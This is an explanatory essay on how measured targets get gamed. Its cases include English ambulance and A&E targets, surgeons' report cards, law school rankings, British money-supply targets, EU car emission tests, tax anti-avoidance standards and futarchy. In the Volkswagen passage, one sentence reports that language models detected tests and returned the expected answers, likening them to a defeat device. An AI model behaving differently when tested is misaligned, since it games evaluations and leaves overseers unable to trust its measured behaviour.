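Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings. Its ambulance service missed the target, and the government lowered the share of calls it had to reach in time to 65 per cent and then to 60. When the English average had passed 75 per cent, Wales and Scotland were both below 60. This makes it hard to argue that the English figures would have improved anyway, or that a target was enough without consequences for missing it.

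Some of the English response times were false. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as the times get longer, with no sudden drop after eight minutes. Inspectors fitted a line to the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number between eight and nine. If the line predicts 50 calls and the records contain 15, somebody has probably shortened the times of the other 35. The inspectors found signs of such "corrections" in about a third of trusts. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but that was because staff rounded the times.

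The inspectors estimated that the worst of these corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, compared with total improvements of up to 20 per cent. But that limit applies only to altered times. Suppose a trust reaches 60 of 100 life-threatening calls in time. If it reclassifies 20 of the late ones as less urgent, it has reached 60 out of 80, or exactly 75 per cent, and the distribution of response times still declines smoothly.

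Ambulance trusts had plenty of room to reclassify emergency calls, since the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Inspectors found hard evidence of deliberate reclassification only once. But a 2006 audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and some had changed a call's category after the job was done.

Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often a patient's heart starts beating again after a cardiac arrest. If ambulances seemed to arrive faster but hearts restarted no more often, inspectors would have good reason to check the recorded times.

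### Shorter waits for operations

English hospitals also had to cut their longest waits for non-emergency treatment, from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a similar health service but put much less pressure on its hospitals. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, which removes the effect of anything that changed both countries equally.

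Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients, with no sign that they treated fewer emergencies or sent people home sooner. Results from an earlier comparison, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), varied with the data source, but the share of patients with long waits fell in every source.

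English hospitals did not game the targets by classifying more patients as exempt. Patients whose treatment doctors had scheduled in advance, such as a course of chemotherapy, didn't count towards the target. Their share rose by 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, but the rise began before the targets did, and hospitals at greater risk of missing their target didn't classify more patients this way.

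Hospitals under more pressure to meet the waiting-time target removed more people from their lists. Propper and colleagues measured that pressure by the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would breach the target unless it treated them within three months. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, took 14 more off the list without admitting them, and suspended 8 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting.

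Propper and colleagues think this was probably better management of the lists, or too rare to do much damage, because death rates among treated patients didn't rise. They accept that those rates leave out people who were never treated. Some death rates fell relative to Scotland, but they fell no faster in the English hospitals under most pressure, so the targets may not have caused the fall.

### Four hours in the emergency department

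Another target was for patients to leave accident and emergency (A&E) within four hours, whether for home, a ward or another hospital. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, according to official figures.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within four hours, but in an independent survey only 77 per cent of patients said so. The survey is a rough check, since people misjudge how long they have waited. Its figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests a real improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures imply. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which made those ambulances unavailable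 for other emergencies.

The recorded waits bunch just below four hours, which shows that the target changed something, but that could be the care or only the paperwork. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching to estimate the effect on patients. They fitted a curve to the waits well away from four hours and used it to estimate how long the other patients would have waited without the target. They then compared actual treatment and deaths with what the curve implied.

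For the patients it affected, the target cut the wait by an average of 21 minutes. Deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, and deaths within a year fell by about 3 per cent. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, but the extra patients got little treatment there. Doctors seem to have made many of these admissions to meet the target, and the admissions helped to raise costs by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at $43,000 for each year of life saved, slightly above the British benchmark they give of $28,000 to $42,000.

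The extra admissions probably don't explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most among patients with severe conditions. Their waits also fell most, but their chance of being admitted rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much.

These estimates assume that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like those who still waited over four hours. The two groups were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small, if anything. The study's more serious limitation is that it followed only A&E patients, so it would have missed any harm to patients whose operations hospitals cancelled to free beds.

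The target has since lost much of its force. The NHS last met it in 2013–14, when the required share was 95 per cent, and managed 74.9 per cent in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Its report *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) found that 10 per cent of patients at the main and specialist departments waited 12 hours or more. The Nuffield Trust's *Over 2 in 5 of most elderly patients wait over 12 hours* found that 43 per cent of over-80s admitted in 2025 had waited that long, compared with 19 per cent of people in their twenties.

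A hospital that can't treat everybody within four hours can raise its score most easily by focusing on patients who need little care. According to Patient Safety Learning, NHS England, which runs the health service, tried to reach an interim target of 78 per cent late in the 2025–26 financial year by focusing on children, patients who didn't need a bed and "near miss" breaches. Critics objected that this ignored the longest waits.

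The target isn't the main cause of those waits, however. At Homerton hospital in London, 972 people waited more than 12 hours while the hospital met its four-hour target. But Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* reports that one bed in six held a patient who was well enough to leave. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) proposes rewarding hospitals for four-hour results only if their 12-hour results are also good, and judging hospitals over quarters and years. When officials paid for good results in March 2025, performance rose that month and dipped the next.

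### Whether the health targets did good overall

The case for the English targets is that waits had been a problem for decades and fell quickly once managers' jobs depended on them. Wales and Scotland didn't threaten managers' jobs in this way, but their patients waited longer. Bevan and Hamblin argue that gaming is partly a sign of success, because managers don't bother to game a system they can safely ignore. On this view, the government's mistake was failing to check the data. When auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole", and propose closing it and making assessment less predictable.

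The case against the targets depends on what happened to care they did not cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which none of the fifty indicators covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an undercount. A trust's star rating was also unrelated to the quality of its adult critical care.

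We know about the eye patients because the hospital filled in incident forms for them. Death rates, which researchers often use as an audit measure because hospitals record deaths reliably, wouldn't have revealed the problem. Researchers can be fairly confident that the targets shortened waits and that the four-hour target prevented some deaths, but they can't subtract harm that nobody recorded. Even with complete records, they would still have to decide how many shorter waits are worth one person's sight, which a comparison with Scotland can't settle.

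### Surgeons who choose their patients

New York State has published death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon since 1989. Survival is much closer to the goal of care than a waiting time is, and the state adjusts the rates for how ill the patients were. By 1992 New York had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country.

A surgeon can improve this figure without operating any better. Suppose 90 patients each have a 1 per cent risk of dying and 10 have an 11 per cent risk, but the state's formula assigns them all the same risk. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect two deaths in 100 operations. A surgeon who turns away the 10 sickest can expect 0.9 deaths in 90, which halves the death rate from 2 to 1 per cent. The patients turned away may be those who would have gained most from surgery.

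According to a summary by Ederer and colleagues, David Dranove and others argued in 2003 that American report cards led doctors to avoid sick patients and seek healthy ones, and may have left patients worse off overall. This is compatible with New York's falling death rate, because that rate covers only people who had the operation. To find the effect on everyone, a researcher has to follow all patients with heart disease, including those surgeons refused.

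Luck also affects death rates. A surgeon of average skill who does 100 operations a year, each with a 2 per cent risk of death, has about a one in seven chance of four or more deaths, at least double the average rate. A surgeon who fears such a year has another reason to refuse difficult cases.

Keeping the results private would reduce the temptation to game them, but probably also the benefit. In a study in Wisconsin, Judith Hibbard and colleagues published a quality report that ranked 24 hospitals, gave a second set their results privately and gave a third set nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve. They didn't lose or gain patients because of the report, so managers seem to have acted to protect their hospitals' reputations.

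### Law schools and a formula with many parts

The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools by a published formula. In 2013 the formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to a school's reputation, 25 per cent to how selective it was, 20 per cent to graduates' jobs and 15 per cent to resources such as staff. This is much broader than a single test score or waiting time, but because the formula adds the parts together, a school can work on each part separately and know roughly how much each improvement will raise its score.

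Ederer and colleagues list tricks that closely match the parts of the ranking. To look more selective, schools cut the number of full-time students. If five students have entrance scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. A school that doesn't admit the lowest two raises its median to 165 without improving its teaching. To improve their employment figures, schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates. They also advertised their professors' research heavily to U.S. News. Since a ranking is relative, a school that refused to use these tricks could drop in the ranking without getting worse.

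In 2010 U.S. News said it would be less open about key details of its method. It made a larger change after Yale and Harvard announced in November 2022 that their law schools would stop supplying data, and many other law schools did the same. U.S. News kept ranking them, using figures that law schools have to publish anyway. In its 2023 edition it put more than half the weight on graduates' jobs and bar exam results, and cut the weight of reputation and entrance scores.

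The new formula is closer to what students want from a law school, and it is no vaguer than the old one. A school now gains less by turning away applicants with low scores. But the formula also began to give full credit for some long-term jobs that schools fund themselves, after deans complained that the old formula penalised public-interest fellowships. A school might fund such a job to place a graduate at a legal-aid charity or to keep one out of the unemployment figures, and the ranking could count both the same way.

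## Three replacements of a narrow measure: money targets, car emission tests and tax rules

U.S. News revised its law school formula after a boycott. Governments have also replaced failing measures, in some cases long enough ago to compare results before and after. Britain moved its target closer to its goal by targeting inflation itself instead of the money supply. European regulators widened the coverage of their car emission tests. Several countries added deliberately vague standards to the precise rules in their tax codes.

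### From broad money to inflation

Economists call a measure of money narrow or broad according to how much it counts. M1, a narrow measure, counts cash and bank deposits that people can withdraw on demand. Sterling M3 (£M3), a broad measure, counts cash and all the sterling deposits that UK residents hold in UK banks, including savings that earn interest. In July 1976 the Labour government published a target for the growth of M3, and that December it switched to £M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currency.

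£M3 had wide coverage, but it was only indirectly connected to the government's goal of low inflation. The government hoped that slower growth in money would lead to slower growth in spending and then in prices. *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture by the Governor of the Bank of England in October 1986, calls the target "an intermediate objective".

Officials didn't choose £M3 because it was a good predictor. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, quotes an internal note of 1977 in which the Bank's economists admitted that they had found no simple equation for the demand for M3. Their equations for M1 were working reasonably well. But £M3 had a useful link to the government's accounts:

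growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + sterling bank lending + flows from abroad

A limit on £M3 therefore put pressure on public spending, and Hotson, who worked at the Bank, thinks this was its real purpose. Fforde (1982), in *Setting monetary objectives*, gives another reason for using an intermediate target. Aiming directly at the final goals would have meant publishing objectives for output and employment, which voters might not have accepted.

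Britain's trouble in the 1970s was with broad money. *goodhart as epistemologist* describes the failure behind Goodhart's law as one of M0, which is mainly cash, but Britain had no M0 target until 1984. The table gives some of the targets and results. The figures up to 1979 come from Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*. In the last row, the target comes from Hansard's *Monetary policy* and the result from Hansard (1987).

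| Year | Measure | Target growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | M3 (unpublished target) | 20% | 27% |
| 1973–74 | M3 (unpublished target) | No more than 15% | 25% |
| 1976–77 | £M3 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977–78 | £M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978–79 | £M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1986–87 | £M3 | 11–15% | 19% |

By the time of the Governor's lecture, £M3 had met only two of its last six annual targets, and one of those only because the government had raised the range.

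Some of the growth in £M3 came from the end of the corset, a scheme under which the Bank penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast. Fforde describes this sort of control as "cosmetic" manipulation of the target. In October 1979 the new Conservative government abolished controls on moving money abroad, so banks could avoid the corset by arranging loans offshore. When the government scrapped the corset in the summer of 1980, this business returned to British banks and £M3 jumped, even where borrowing had not increased.

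Most of the trouble, though, came from competition rather than gaming. Banks began to compete with building societies (savings institutions that lend for house purchases) for both mortgages and savings. Because banks were offering savers better terms, the share of the big London banks' deposits in accounts that paid no interest or needed seven days' notice fell from 71 per cent in 1980 to 41 per cent in 1985. People and companies held more money as savings, so a given amount of £M3 went with less spending, and the ratio of national income to broad money fell by about 4 per cent a year. This resembles causal Goodhart, because the government's deregulation had helped to change the relationship it was relying on.

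Wide coverage probably made £M3 more vulnerable, because it included the fastest-growing deposits, interest-bearing savings, which M1 mostly left out. But M1 was affected too when banks started paying interest on current accounts, and by 1982 one of the Bank's economists had concluded that the equations for M1 were "useless for policy".

Inflation, which the £M3 target was meant to reduce, fell even though Britain was missing the target. It peaked at 21.9 per cent in May 1980, dropped below 10 per cent in April 1982 and was around 3 per cent at the time of the Governor's lecture. Following the target more strictly could have done serious harm. In 1980 the economy was in a deep recession, but £M3 was growing so fast that it seemed to require higher interest rates. Gordon Richardson, then the Governor, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that reads warm when there is frost on the ground. The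 government cut interest rates from 17 to 14 per cent that year, although £M3 was well above its target range.

The authorities also found ways to lower the figure. They sold more government debt than they needed to, which drew money out of bank deposits, and used the proceeds to buy short-term company debt from the banks. £M3 then grew more slowly, but companies could borrow as much as before. Critics alleged that some company treasurers used this arrangement to borrow cheaply and lend the money on at a profit.

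By 1982 the government had widened its coverage further, using one target range for three measures of money and a list of other indicators, such as the exchange rate. Hotson writes that "everyone could focus on what they liked best". This let officials ignore a misleading number, but they could also nearly always find a number to justify what they wanted to do. In 1987 the government stopped setting a target for broad money.

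Britain next targeted its exchange rate, until the markets forced it out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. A month later the government began targeting inflation itself, at 1 to 4 per cent a year. In 1997 it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and a narrower target. The Bank mostly hit this target over the next quarter-century, apart from overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021 to 2023, when inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent.

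We can't credit the new target with the whole improvement, because most of the fall in inflation came before it. Allen (2022) notes in *Models of Central Banking* that the independent central bank aiming at stable prices emerged after inflation had generally declined in the 1980s. Inflation had fallen similarly in other large economies. The Bank's independence may also have mattered more than the target, although it came five years later. But inflation targeting has lasted more than thirty years, compared with less than one for the strict version of the £M3 target.

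A price index is harder for the Bank of England to game than £M3 was, because the Bank doesn't compile the index. A government that controls its statisticians can still falsify one. Argentina understated its inflation for years, and the International Monetary Fund censured it in 2013.

Critics of inflation targeting mostly object to what it leaves out. Inflation was low and steady in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, while banks built up dangerous risks that the price index didn't cover. Higher energy prices cause a different problem, because the Bank can then bring inflation down quickly only by reducing output and employment. Since 2013 its instructions have allowed it to miss the target temporarily to avoid those losses.

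Another difficulty is that interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect, so the Bank has to act on a forecast of inflation. The forecast is still an intermediate quantity that guides its decisions, but officials can drop a bad forecasting method without giving up the target. Pudner, in *The critical role of “broad money”*, complains that the Bank has paid too little attention to broad money in making these judgements, and welcomes its return to the Bank's reports. Broad money may be more useful there than it was as a target, since nobody now has a reason to manage the figure.

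### From a gentle laboratory test to more realistic driving

European regulators measure a car's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. The old pattern, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted about 20 minutes and consisted mostly of gentle acceleration and steady driving. Carmakers knew the exact pattern and could tune their cars to it. The procedure also let them prepare the test car in ways that lowered the measured emissions.

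Carmakers had a stronger reason to lower their official emissions figures from 2009, when the European Union (EU) set limits on the average official emissions of each company's new cars. Many governments also taxed cars by their official figures. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 per cent more on the road than in the test. For cars registered in 2016, the gap was about 37 per cent, so a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre typically emitted 137. Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions under the old test fell by 26 per cent, but emissions on the road fell by only 12 per cent.

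Volkswagen's fraud concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software, called a defeat device, that detected a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The language models that detected a test and returned the expected answer behaved in the same way. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board, and American regulators accused the company in September 2015.

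In September 2017, the EU began to introduce two reforms, one of which was a road test with portable equipment. The test limits emissions of nitrogen oxides and particles, but not carbon dioxide. At first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. A road test covers more conditions than a laboratory test, is closer to the goal, and is less predictable because traffic and weather vary. If cars have become cleaner since then, any of these changes could be responsible, as could the fear of another scandal.

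The reform that affected carbon dioxide was a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure. It is about ten minutes longer than the old test, has higher speeds and harder acceleration, and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. Its rules are as exact as the old ones, so the reform is a fairly clean trial of making a measure broader without making it fuzzier.

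For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues compared the official figures from both cycles with fuel use that German drivers reported on a website. The gap was 30 per cent under the old cycle and about 8 per cent under the new one. The change of test must account for most of that difference, because roads, fuel prices and driving habits were the same. The new test made the official figures more accurate but didn't reduce road emissions.

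Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use. The European Environment Agency explains that the EU collects these readings to check whether the laboratory figures still represent real driving, which makes them an audit measure. The table shows how far road emissions exceeded official figures under the new cycle:

| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, drivers' reports | Same types of car, fuel meters | Plug-in hybrids, fuel meters |
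|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8% | No data | No data |
| 2021 | About 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 11–12% | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 12% | 19% | 401% |

The gap is larger in the meter data than in drivers' reports, probably because the meter data include more company cars, which tend to have larger gaps than private ones. The rise from 8 per cent in 2018 to 18 per cent in 2021 therefore comes largely from a change of data source. The figures for 2023 are the least certain, because the meter data covered only 13 per cent of that year's petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, against about 41 per cent for 2021.

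Carmakers may have made the new test cycle at first seem more accurate than it was. The EU planned to base later limits on official results from 2020, so a company with high results that year would find those limits easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some companies were inflating their results, for example by starting tests with a flat battery. If this was common, it would have shrunk the early gap between official and real-world results, and part of the gap's later growth would have come from companies no longer inflating their results.

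### Plug-in hybrids and the share of electric driving

The new cycle works much worse for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the driver can charge. Their official figure depends on the share of driving assumed to use the battery, which rises with the car's electric range.

Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 80 per cent electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives electrically only 30 per cent of the time, the car actually emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times the official figure. If the company then fits a bigger battery, and the formula assumes 86 per cent, the official figure drops to 21 grams. But if the owner charges the car no more than before, it still emits 105 grams, which is five times the new official figure.

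Something similar seems to have happened with car emissions. According to Transport & Environment, a campaign group, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had 25 per cent more electric range than those registered in 2021 but emitted 5 per cent more on the road. The gap between official and real emissions must therefore have widened mainly because the official figures fell. The Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) puts the real share of electric driving at only 27 to 31 per cent. It adds that the test's definition of battery mode sets no minimum distance on electricity alone, so the engine can run for much of the time in that mode.

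This measure can fail even if no one falsifies anything. Carmakers respond to the formula, buyers respond to the tax breaks that come with a low official figure, and a driver whose employer pays for petrol has little reason to plug the car in. Testing the car at more speeds can't fix this, because the error comes from an assumption about the owner's behaviour.

The EU began applying a less generous formula in 2025 and scheduled another correction for 2027. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend the later corrections. Cars registered up to 2023 can't show whether the new formula works.

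Across all new cars, average official emissions under the new cycle fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and estimated road emissions fell by 15 per cent. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the official figure still fell by 16 per cent, but road emissions fell by only 1 per cent. Nearly all the real improvement therefore came from people buying battery-electric cars. The EU also tightened its limits in the same period, so carmakers were under more pressure to do well on the new test than they had been on the old one when it was introduced. Electric cars may also develop a gap between official and real energy use. Dutch data in TNO (2025) show real use rising, largely because the cars are getting heavier, while official use declines slightly.

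Díaz and colleagues recommend using the fuel meters to correct each company's limits if its gap grows. This would bring the target much closer to the goal, and total fuel use is harder to fake than a short test. But it would also turn the audit measure into a target, so regulators would need another check, such as fuel sales or random inspections of the meters. Carmakers would also be held partly responsible for how their customers drive.

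### Precise tax rules and vague standards

With a precise tax rule, people know in advance exactly what they will owe. A standard leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards whether, for example, a transaction had a genuine business purpose. In an experiment, executives reported a lease less aggressively when the accounting standard was less precise, and some lawyers expect taxpayers to respond to less precise tax law in the same way.

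When tax rules are precise, people can see what is still exempt and switch to it. In the 1990s, some British employers paid bonuses in gold bars because they owed national insurance contributions (a payroll tax) on cash but not on most payments in kind. When the government extended the charge to gold, employers moved on to other assets, such as fine wine.

*Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009) cites the American law professor David Weisbach's argument that vagueness reduces this kind of gaming. He notes that a simple rule gives sensible results for common transactions but wrong results for some rare ones. These errors do little harm in most areas of law because the cases stay rare, but tax advisers search for the errors and sell clients transactions that exploit them, so the cases become common. Legislators can add more detailed rules, but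 these have errors too. A general standard can cover a scheme that nobody foresaw, so the rules beneath it can stay simple.

American courts have used such standards since at least 1935, when the Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory. She had followed every step the law required for a tax-free company reorganisation, using a company that existed for only a few days. The Court held that the law was not meant to cover this kind of transaction. In 1994 the US Treasury issued a regulation that lets officials recast partnership deals that conflict with the intent of the partnership rules. Congress wrote the courts' test of "economic substance" into the tax code in 2010. In 2013 Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule that covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

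Vagueness alone may not deter much. Suppose a scheme would save a company £100, officials have a 50 per cent chance of noticing it, and a court would then strike it down 60 per cent of the time, so that it fails 30 per cent of the time overall. If the company only has to pay the tax it owed, it still expects to gain £70 before advisers' fees. With a penalty of 40 per cent of the tax, which the American law of 2010 imposes on undisclosed schemes, the expected gain is £58. At that penalty, the scheme stops being worthwhile only if it fails more than 71 per cent of the time. Fear of risk or bad publicity could deter a company sooner, but so could an exact rule with frequent audits.

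Ederer and colleagues' model of random pay doesn't settle the question either. Unlike the agent in that model, a company considering a tax scheme doesn't know the possible rulings and their odds, and the government isn't trying to get it to balance its effort between two tasks. Random audits are closer to the model, because the rule stays clear and only the checking is unpredictable.

### Whether anti-avoidance rules work

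Direct evidence on the effect of these rules is much scarcer than evidence on money or cars. The British rule has caught some schemes. In 2017 the panel that advises on it considered another arrangement for rewarding staff with gold and decided that it wasn't reasonable. This shows that a standard can catch a scheme that earlier rules had failed to stop, but it doesn't show that fewer people now try them.

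HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, estimates that it loses less than half as much to avoidance as it did in the mid-2000s. Since 2004 promoters have had to report many of their schemes to the authority, and since 2014 it has been able to demand disputed tax before a case is decided. Either of these precise rules could have reduced avoidance on its own, so the fall can't be credited to the vaguer general rule.

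Standards also bring their own forms of gaming. A company can add a plausible business purpose to the paperwork for a deal whose real purpose is to save tax. During the American tax shelter boom around 2000, promoters sold schemes with letters in which lawyers said the scheme would probably survive in court. Such a letter could protect the client from penalties even if the scheme failed. The 2010 law removed that protection for transactions without economic substance.

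Judges don't apply the standards consistently. Jonathan Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, explains that the traditional tests weigh many facts about a taxpayer's case but ignore the tax law at issue. Some judges consider that law anyway, which adds to the confusion. Choi proposes that judges presume Congress didn't intend to allow an abusive scheme, unless the law's text or purpose shows otherwise. Another remedy is to write the standard into law, but Steven Bank, in *Codifying Judicial Doctrines*, asks whether this would only produce more rules.

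One objection to vague tax rules is that their uncertainty deters honest business as well as avoidance. Suppose a genuine reorganisation would make a company £20 better off, but there is a 15 per cent chance that a court would mistake it for an avoidance scheme and charge £140 in tax and penalties. The expected cost is £21, so the company drops a useful plan. Where the tax authority offers advance rulings, the company could ask for one, but an adviser could use the same service to find out how far a scheme can go.

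The rule-of-law objection is that people should be able to know what they owe before they act, and that legislatures, not officials or judges, should set taxes. *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021) describes how American judges who stick closely to the text of a law have increasingly limited or rejected anti-abuse doctrines on such grounds. Their critics reply that this legitimises abusive shelters and takes away a tool that courts need.

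The objection is strong when a standard applies to ordinary transactions, and weaker when a taxpayer has paid an adviser to find a result that the legislature plainly didn't intend. The British rule is meant to reflect this difference by covering only extreme cases. This makes planning easier for honest companies, but it also lets companies plan moderately aggressive schemes with little fear of the rule. Advisers learn more about where the limit is from each published decision, so a standard that courts apply often will gradually become more like a rule.

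## Decision markets and collective funding that depend on a measure of success

A tax court can wait to see a scheme before deciding whether it is abusive, but people who make a bet have to agree in advance on what will settle it. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government that runs on bets, which would tie every policy to one exact measure of how well the country is doing. Several online organisations now make some of their decisions this way. Others pay for useful work after it is done, and use votes or measures to decide how useful it was.

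### How a market would choose a policy

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes a system of government called futarchy. Hanson argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they fail to use what informed people know, and that speculative markets are better at gathering this knowledge. In one study he cites, betting markets predicted American presidential elections better than national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it. Traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect the measure, and a policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure.

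Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 1, and an official asset will eventually pay one dollar times the country's score. When someone proposes building a railway, two markets in this asset open. Trades in the "adopt" market count only if the railway goes ahead, and those in the "reject" market only if it doesn't. The exchange cancels and refunds all trades in the market whose condition isn't met.

If the asset costs 54 cents in the "adopt" market and 50 cents in the "reject" market, traders expect the railway to raise the score from 0.50 to 0.54. Someone who expects a score of 0.58 with the railway can buy at 54 cents. If the railway goes ahead and the score turns out to be 0.57, that trader gains 3 cents. If it doesn't go ahead, the trader gets the 54 cents back, so they only need to consider what would happen with the railway. Hanson suggests that a result could count as clear if, for example,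 the price gap is at least twice the difference between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. If that difference is 1 cent and the 4-cent gap lasts both weeks, the railway becomes law.

A conditional price can mislead if the decision reveals hidden information. For example, traders may expect a company's shares to fall if its board sacks the chief executive, because a sacking would suggest that the board had seen bad news. Sacking the executive could still be the best choice. To address this, Hanson proposes having people with inside information trade in the market, or having market prices determine the decision within a short, fixed period.

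### Right about the measure, wrong about welfare

Traders make money by predicting the official score, whatever it leaves out. Suppose the score is based on national output, and somebody proposes a subsidy for parents who mind each other's children for pay. Output statistics count paid childcare but not parents' care of their own children, so the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. If families disliked the arrangement, a perfect measure of welfare might fall to 0.48. A trader who foresaw this harm and sold the "adopt" asset at 50 cents would lose 4 cents on each one to a buyer who had noticed the flaw in the statistics.

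Better-informed traders would therefore help futarchy predict the measure more accurately without making it safer. Hanson's illustrative rules would also reward the person who proposed the subsidy. Anyone could pay $100,000 to propose a policy, and would receive $1 million if the market approved it. This would give people a good reason to search for policies that exploit the measure, even if every trader and statistician were honest.

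### Output, surveys, indices and token prices

How much harm this does depends on the measure. Hanson suggests starting with gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, and improving on it. One simple version adds up the square roots of different groups' output. If two groups produce 100 and 25, the total is 10 + 5 = 15. Another 11 units of output would raise the total by 1 if they went to the poorer group, but by only 0.54 if they went to the richer one. This version weighs income differently from GDP but doesn't cover anything more. Representatives could also add lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness to the measure.

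| Measure | Coverage | Closeness to welfare | A way to raise it without raising welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head | Mostly paid production | A step towards welfare | Turn unpaid work into paid work |
| Composite index | Whatever its designers include | Depends on the components and their weights | Push the component that is cheapest for its weight |
| One question on life satisfaction | Potentially everything, but with uneven weights | Close to how people judge their lives | Change how people use the scale, or who answers |
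| Price of an organisation's token | Whatever investors expect to affect its value | Close to what investors want, further from what others want | Benefit investors at other people's expense |

All of these measures have precise rules, so none is fuzzy in that sense. Each survey answer is a personal judgement, but the formula that averages the answers is exact.

In *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues describe evidence that people's answers to questions about life satisfaction don't match what they choose. Such a question seems to solve the problem of choosing components, since people can take everything they care about into account. But in a study of hypothetical choices, people were more likely to pick an option with a higher income than to expect that option to make them happier or more satisfied. The researchers conclude that national output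 probably gives income too much weight and single survey questions give it too little.

This matters more once a government tries to raise the score. Suppose people value a unit of income as much as a unit of anything else, but the survey picks up only half of any gain in income. A government that could raise either income by 3 units or everything else by 2 would choose the second, because the score would rise by 2 instead of 1.5. People would then gain one unit less welfare than they could have, even if no one gamed the survey. Benjamin and colleagues worry that a government maximising life satisfaction might spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support. They argue that targeting a single survey question is guaranteed not to backfire only if its score can never rise while overall well-being falls.

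They would rather combine many questions into one index, though they say this still has theoretical and practical problems. Wider coverage would make it harder for a government to neglect something entirely, but Cross and colleagues showed that badly wrong weights can do as much damage as omissions.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that futarchy would increase measurement errors as well as welfare. He replies that any government that learns from crude statistics takes the same risk, and that businesses often manage it when they set targets for managers or sales staff. But a business can usually overrule a target that produces an absurd result, whereas under futarchy's basic rule the market's estimate determines which policies become law.

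Another objection draws on Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher who neglects whatever the test leaves out. Hanson answers that strong rewards for a noisy measure cause problems there because the teacher dislikes risk and the teacher's effort is hidden. Traders are roughly neutral about risk and don't carry out the policies, so a welfare measure can include things that are very hard to measure. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres, and the median ranking could count towards the score.

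This deals well with noise, which traders can average out, but not with distortion. Unlike the traders, the officials and companies affected by the policies have to put in hidden effort. A property developer who needed a good ranking could spend money on the streets the commissioners were likely to visit.

Hanson would limit outright corruption by having several agencies measure the same thing and using the median. He thinks few people could bias a decision by tampering with the measure, because they would have to convince traders that they would alter it under one decision but not the other. Someone who only wants to win a bet has an easier task. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around commercial betting markets.

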